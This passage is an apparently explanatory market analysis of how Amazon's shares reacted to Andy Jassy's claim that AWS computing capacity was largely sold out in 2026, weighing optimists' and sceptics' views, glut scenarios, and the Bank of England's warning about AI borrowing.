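Many investors probably heard the news only after trading ended for the week. The podcast came out on Friday 23 October, and Collins posted the Reuters report about two hours after the New York exchanges closed, though Reuters may have sent it out earlier.

The S&P 500 fell 0.5% that day and the Nasdaq 0.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026). Consumer discretionary companies lost well over 1%. Amazon is one of the largest of them, so its shares are unlikely to have jumped. The following Monday, the Nasdaq gained 0.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 closes up 0.67% as Nasdaq leads the broad market higher* (2026).

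Investors were already nervous before the podcast, and the Nasdaq had fallen 2.6% the previous day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) quotes Paul Nolte, a market strategist at the advisory firm Murphy & Sylvest, as saying that investors were starting to see "some holes in the AI story".

The table compares Amazon's moves with the Nasdaq's on five other days. The July figures come from NTB's *Apple stupte mens Amazon klatret på Wall Street* and those for 19 October from 金融界. For 29 October, Amazon's fall comes from 凤凰网's *亚马逊2026年Q3财报* (2026) and the Nasdaq's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Nasdaq Leads the Selling* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026) covers 30 October. For 5 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Drops 5.5%, Erasing Around $155 Billion in One Session* (2026)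 gives Amazon's price at 11 am, while The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's fall over the whole day.

| Date | Main news | Amazon | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Amazon's second-quarter results | +15.3% | +1.0% |
| 19 October | Report of idle Nvidia racks | +5.0% | +1.1% |
| 29 October | Alphabet's results | −4.2% | −1.6% |
| 30 October | Amazon's third-quarter results | −1.4% | −2.9% |
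| 5 November | Sell-off in AI shares | −5.6% by 11 am | −5.5% |

Amazon's stock rose most after the July call on which Jassy forecast a shortage through 2027 and called demand for 2028 striking. The shortage may not explain the rise, because Amazon had also just reported much better results than investors expected, including a jump in AWS's growth. Analysts took this as a sign that its AI spending was beginning to pay off.

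The rise in Amazon's shares on 19 October is harder to attribute to the day's main news about AWS, a report of servers waiting for electricity, which gave investors little reason to buy. Morgan Stanley raised its target for Amazon's share price the same day, which may have mattered more to them.

Comparing Amazon's shares with the Nasdaq removes some of the market's general movement, but not all the other causes. On 29 October, before Amazon had published any results, its shares fell 2.7 percentage points more than the index. Alphabet's shares were having their worst day in more than two decades, and investors probably feared similar news from Amazon.

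When Amazon's results came out that evening, its shares fell by as much as 7% in after-hours trading. Much of the disappointment came from outside AWS. Amazon reported earnings of $1.89 a share, below the $1.97 analysts had expected, according to MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026). Advertising sales grew 12% instead of the expected 18%, partly because Amazon had held its Prime Day sale in the previous quarter. Amazon's forecast of operating income for the Christmas quarter also disappointed Wall Street, Herrera reported.

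By the end of the next day, the shares had lost only 1.4%, half as much as the Nasdaq. Jassy's forecast of 40% growth for AWS, which he gave on the call after the results, may have reassured some investors who had sold.

The shares then recovered quickly. They gained 7% in early trading on 4 November, the day after the American midterm elections, according to Moadel's *Amazon Rallies 7%, Apple and Microsoft Climb 5%* (2026). They fell back in the next day's sell-off, but Byerly's *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Shares Climb 1.5%* (2026) gives a price of $270.87 at midday on 10 November. That was about 13% above their close on 30 October. The wider market did worse. On 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), 7% lower than on the day of the podcast.

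Amazon's shares often moved 4 or 5% in a day during this period, so a 1% effect from the podcast would be almost impossible to detect, even though 1% of a $2.8 trillion company is $28 billion. A share price should also respond only to news that investors didn't expect. They had known about the shortage since at least July, and Jassy gave them few new numbers.

### The case for a full order book

Analysts who favor Amazon see the shortage as a reason for confidence. With so many customers already signed up, AWS's growth depends mainly on how fast it can build capacity, which makes several years of revenue easier to predict.

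Jeffrey Favuzza, on the trading desk of the investment bank Jefferies, called AWS's outlook "a bright spot" in an otherwise weak set of forecasts. According to MarketWatch, he noted that cloud companies almost never give a forecast for several years ahead. He also thought AWS could beat 40% if Amazon counts its planned sales of Trainium chips to outside customers.

If AWS earns about $176 billion in 2026, growth of 40% a year would take it to about $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028. Jassy also said AWS could become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. Getting there by 2031 would require growth of about 43% a year after 2028, while getting there by 2036 would require 14%. The signed contracts make the 2027 figure fairly credible, but they provide little evidence about the 2030s.

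Brent Thill, an analyst at the same bank, called Amazon's third quarter "mostly weak". AWS grew 39.3%, beating the average published forecast of 38%, but Thill said large investors had hoped for more than 40%.

AWS's sales fell short of expectations by about $230 million, or half a day's sales. At the price OpenAI pays for Trainium capacity, a 200 MW data hall would earn that much in a little over two months. If AWS really is limited by supply, opening one such hall slightly earlier could have closed the gap, so the miss gives investors little evidence about demand.

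Most analysts already recommended Amazon before the podcast. In late September, Google's stock page listed 41 ratings, of which 39 were "buy" and none were "sell". The average price target was $331, a third above the share price at the time. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo had a target of $338 and Mark Shmulik of Bernstein had one of $320.

These ratings are weak evidence, however. Investment banks earn fees from companies like Amazon and rarely tell clients to sell those companies' shares. A price target also covers the whole company, including its retail and advertising businesses, so an analyst can recommend Amazon without examining how much of its 2028 capacity AWS has sold.

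### Horowitz and the price of bandwidth

Ben Horowitz made a bolder version of the favorable argument in mid-October, before the podcast came out, saying Jassy had told him that AI computing was sold out beyond 2028. On the podcast, Jassy claimed only that "a good chunk" of 2028 was gone, as quoted by The Information. Jassy may have put it more strongly in private or been talking about the whole industry, or Horowitz may have overstated what he heard, so the public statement is the better guide to AWS.

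Horowitz contrasted this shortage with the end of the dot-com boom. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and the price of bandwidth fell from $1,500 to $50 a megabit between 1999 and 2001. He argued that if AI were a bubble of the same kind, computing should be getting cheap because nobody wanted it, but customers are queuing for it.

He is right about an important difference. Much of the fibre lay unused, while cloud providers have found customers for even their old GPUs. A company that wanted to carry more data in 2001 had many more sellers to choose from than a laboratory that wants a gigawatt of capacity in 2027.

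But bandwidth was expensive in 1999, too. The $1,500 price came before the collapse, when telecoms executives were telling investors that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, though it was doubling about once a year. Prices at that point showed little sign of a glut. Horowitz is comparing a boom that has ended with one that is still going on, and a shortage in 2026 doesn't rule out a glut in 2029.

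The comparison also depends on which unit of AI is matched to a megabit. If it is an hour on a GPU, the price rose for much of 2026, as you would expect from Horowitz's argument. If it is an answer from an AI model, the price has fallen even faster than the price of bandwidth did. Bandwidth fell from $1,500 to $50 per megabit in two years, or about 5.5-fold a year, while Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given AI result falls 13-fold a year.

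As this second comparison suggests, a queue for chips can hide the risk that efficiency gains will create a glut. Part of the telecoms glut came from better equipment, which sent many colors of light through a single fibre and multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. More efficient AI models can similarly let data centers produce more answers with the chips they already have. So far, customers have responded to cheaper answers by asking for many more of them. If they stopped doing so, providers could end up with too much computing capacity without installing another chip.

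A glut of GPUs would probably be shorter than the glut of fibre, because a server lasts five or six years and a cable lasts for decades. Future customers would benefit because the surplus would wear out quickly, but the owners would have only a few years to earn their money back.

Horowitz also has a financial interest in the answer, because his firm invests in AI companies. But he knows the danger from experience. In 1999 he co-founded Loudcloud, which ran websites for other companies. Many of its customers were start-ups that ran out of money when the dot-com boom ended.

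### What can go wrong when everything is sold

Sceptics can accept that AWS has signed the contracts and still doubt that this is good news.

Late construction makes a provider look more sold out. Suppose AWS plans to have 12 GW in 2027 and has sold 9 GW, or 75%. If 2 GW of the new capacity slips into 2028, the share sold rises to 90%, with no new customers or additional revenue. Jassy gave no gigawatt figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of his "largely" sold-out claim reflects sales and how much reflects delays.

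By April 2026, about half of the American data centers due to start that year faced delay or cancellation, according to 龙, and developers were building only about 5 GW of a planned 16 GW. TechSpot describes AWS's stored Nvidia racks as part of the same wider problem. Bernstein's view that permits, cooling, power and hardware will rarely be ready together suggests such delays are normal, though they still postpone revenue.

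Bernstein is not clearly sceptical, though. Shmulik, its Amazon analyst, rated the shares a buy only a few weeks before the report on the racks. An investor can expect AWS to open some halls late and still think the shares are underpriced.

Other sceptics worry more about whether the AI laboratories can keep raising the money to pay for what they have ordered. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, two weeks after the sell-off, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That makes Anthropic much less likely to default in the next year or two, but its contract with AWS runs until 2036.

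Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, doubts the demand itself. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* (2023), he argued that investors were valuing the technology as if it would create trillion-dollar markets, while its revenue was small and came mostly from writing code and text. He thought many businesses would not rely on the models because their output often contained made-up information.

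Marcus underestimated how much customers would soon pay. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the demand already exists. But part of his argument still holds, because revenue also has to cover the cost of computing, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Jassy himself expects most ordinary business software to take years to adopt inference.

Past shortages give sceptics another reason for caution. When customers place the same order with several suppliers, each supplier may expand to meet it. In 2000, for example, Cisco could not make network equipment fast enough. The next year it wrote off more than $2 billion of stock that its customers no longer wanted.

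A glut can develop even if demand keeps rising. Suppose customers want 14 GW of computing and the industry has 10 GW. Four providers each decide to build 4 GW to fill the shortfall, so two years later the industry has 26 GW. If demand has grown by 30% a year, customers want 23.7 GW, which leaves the providers with over 2 GW too much. Prices would have to fall until customers bought the excess.

Grid connections are slow, so the four providers probably can't all build 4 GW in two years, which makes this less likely in AI than in network equipment. The danger remains, but it may not come until the end of the decade.

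### Scarce computing and nervous money

According to 龙, Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, wrote in an internal note on 16 October that the scarcity of usable computing was undeniable. He pointed out that even the A100, a GPU from 2020, still rented for a respectable price. He thought the scarcity was good for companies that already owned computing capacity and had the power to run it.

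However, Privorotsky also thought too much capital was chasing too few powered data centers. He expected investors to keep repricing AI assets, sometimes gradually, sometimes violently, and warned that this could become a risk to the whole financial system.

Repricing means that investors change what they will pay for the same future income. Suppose a data center earns $10 million a year for 30 years. An investor who wants a return of 6% a year would pay about $138 million for it. If interest rates rise or the investment looks riskier, and the investor wants 8%, the price falls 18% to about $113 million, even though every customer is still paying.

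Scarce computing capacity doesn't protect the people who finance it. Interest rates made this a practical concern in October, when the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Investors in AI take much more risk, so they will want a considerably higher return.

Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment company Man Group, told Reuters on the day of the podcast that companies might invest less in AI data centers in 2027 than projected, The Straits Times reported. Lower spending would hurt builders and chip makers, but it could help AWS if demand holds up, because fewer rival data centers would open in 2028 and 2029. If companies cut back because AI sales had disappointed, AWS would suffer too.

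### The Bank of England's warning

Most people who comment on AI computing benefit if others agree with them. The Bank of England's opinion deserves particular attention because the Bank neither sells computing nor promotes shares.

In its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one place more likely to spread.

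A pension fund might lend money to a company that rents its GPUs to a cloud provider, which rents them to a laboratory. If the laboratory stops paying, the loss may pass through the cloud provider and the GPU owner to the pension fund. When lenders can't see who owes what, they may also stop lending to companies that have done nothing wrong, including ones whose data centers are full.

The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" by some measures, even after the autumn's falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits people expected. Its warning about prices and debt is compatible with what Jassy said about AWS's capacity.

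Regulators are also biased, toward caution, because people blame a central bank much more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes. The Bank was also looking at the whole system, and its warning applies more strongly to heavily indebted companies such as CoreWeave than to Amazon, which is one of the borrowers best able to repay.

### Where the two sides disagree

Optimists and sceptics reach different conclusions, but both can accept that AWS has a $578 billion backlog, that Amazon is spending more cash than it brings in, and that powered computing capacity was scarce in 2026. Privorotsky insists on the scarcity as firmly as any optimist.

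Amazon could settle some of their disagreements by publishing figures, such as how long racks wait for power and how many gigawatts AWS has sold for 2028. They also disagree about how much ordinary businesses will pay for AI in a few years, which nobody can know yet. Marcus and Horowitz disagree most on this question.

Analysts and investors disagree about what the delayed American data centers mean for AWS. Optimists think the delays will keep computing scarce and let AWS keep its prices up, while sceptics think AWS may fail to deliver what it has sold. Both views are reasonable, and both could turn out to be true at different sites.

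Differences of this kind can produce very different valuations. Suppose an Amazon share will be worth $330 if AWS meets its forecasts and $180 if the boom ends in a glut. An investor who puts the chance of success at 90% should be willing to pay up to $315, while one who puts it at 50% should pay no more than $255, even if they agree on every figure in Amazon's accounts. On the same assumptions, the price of about $271 on 10 November implies a roughly 60% chance of success.
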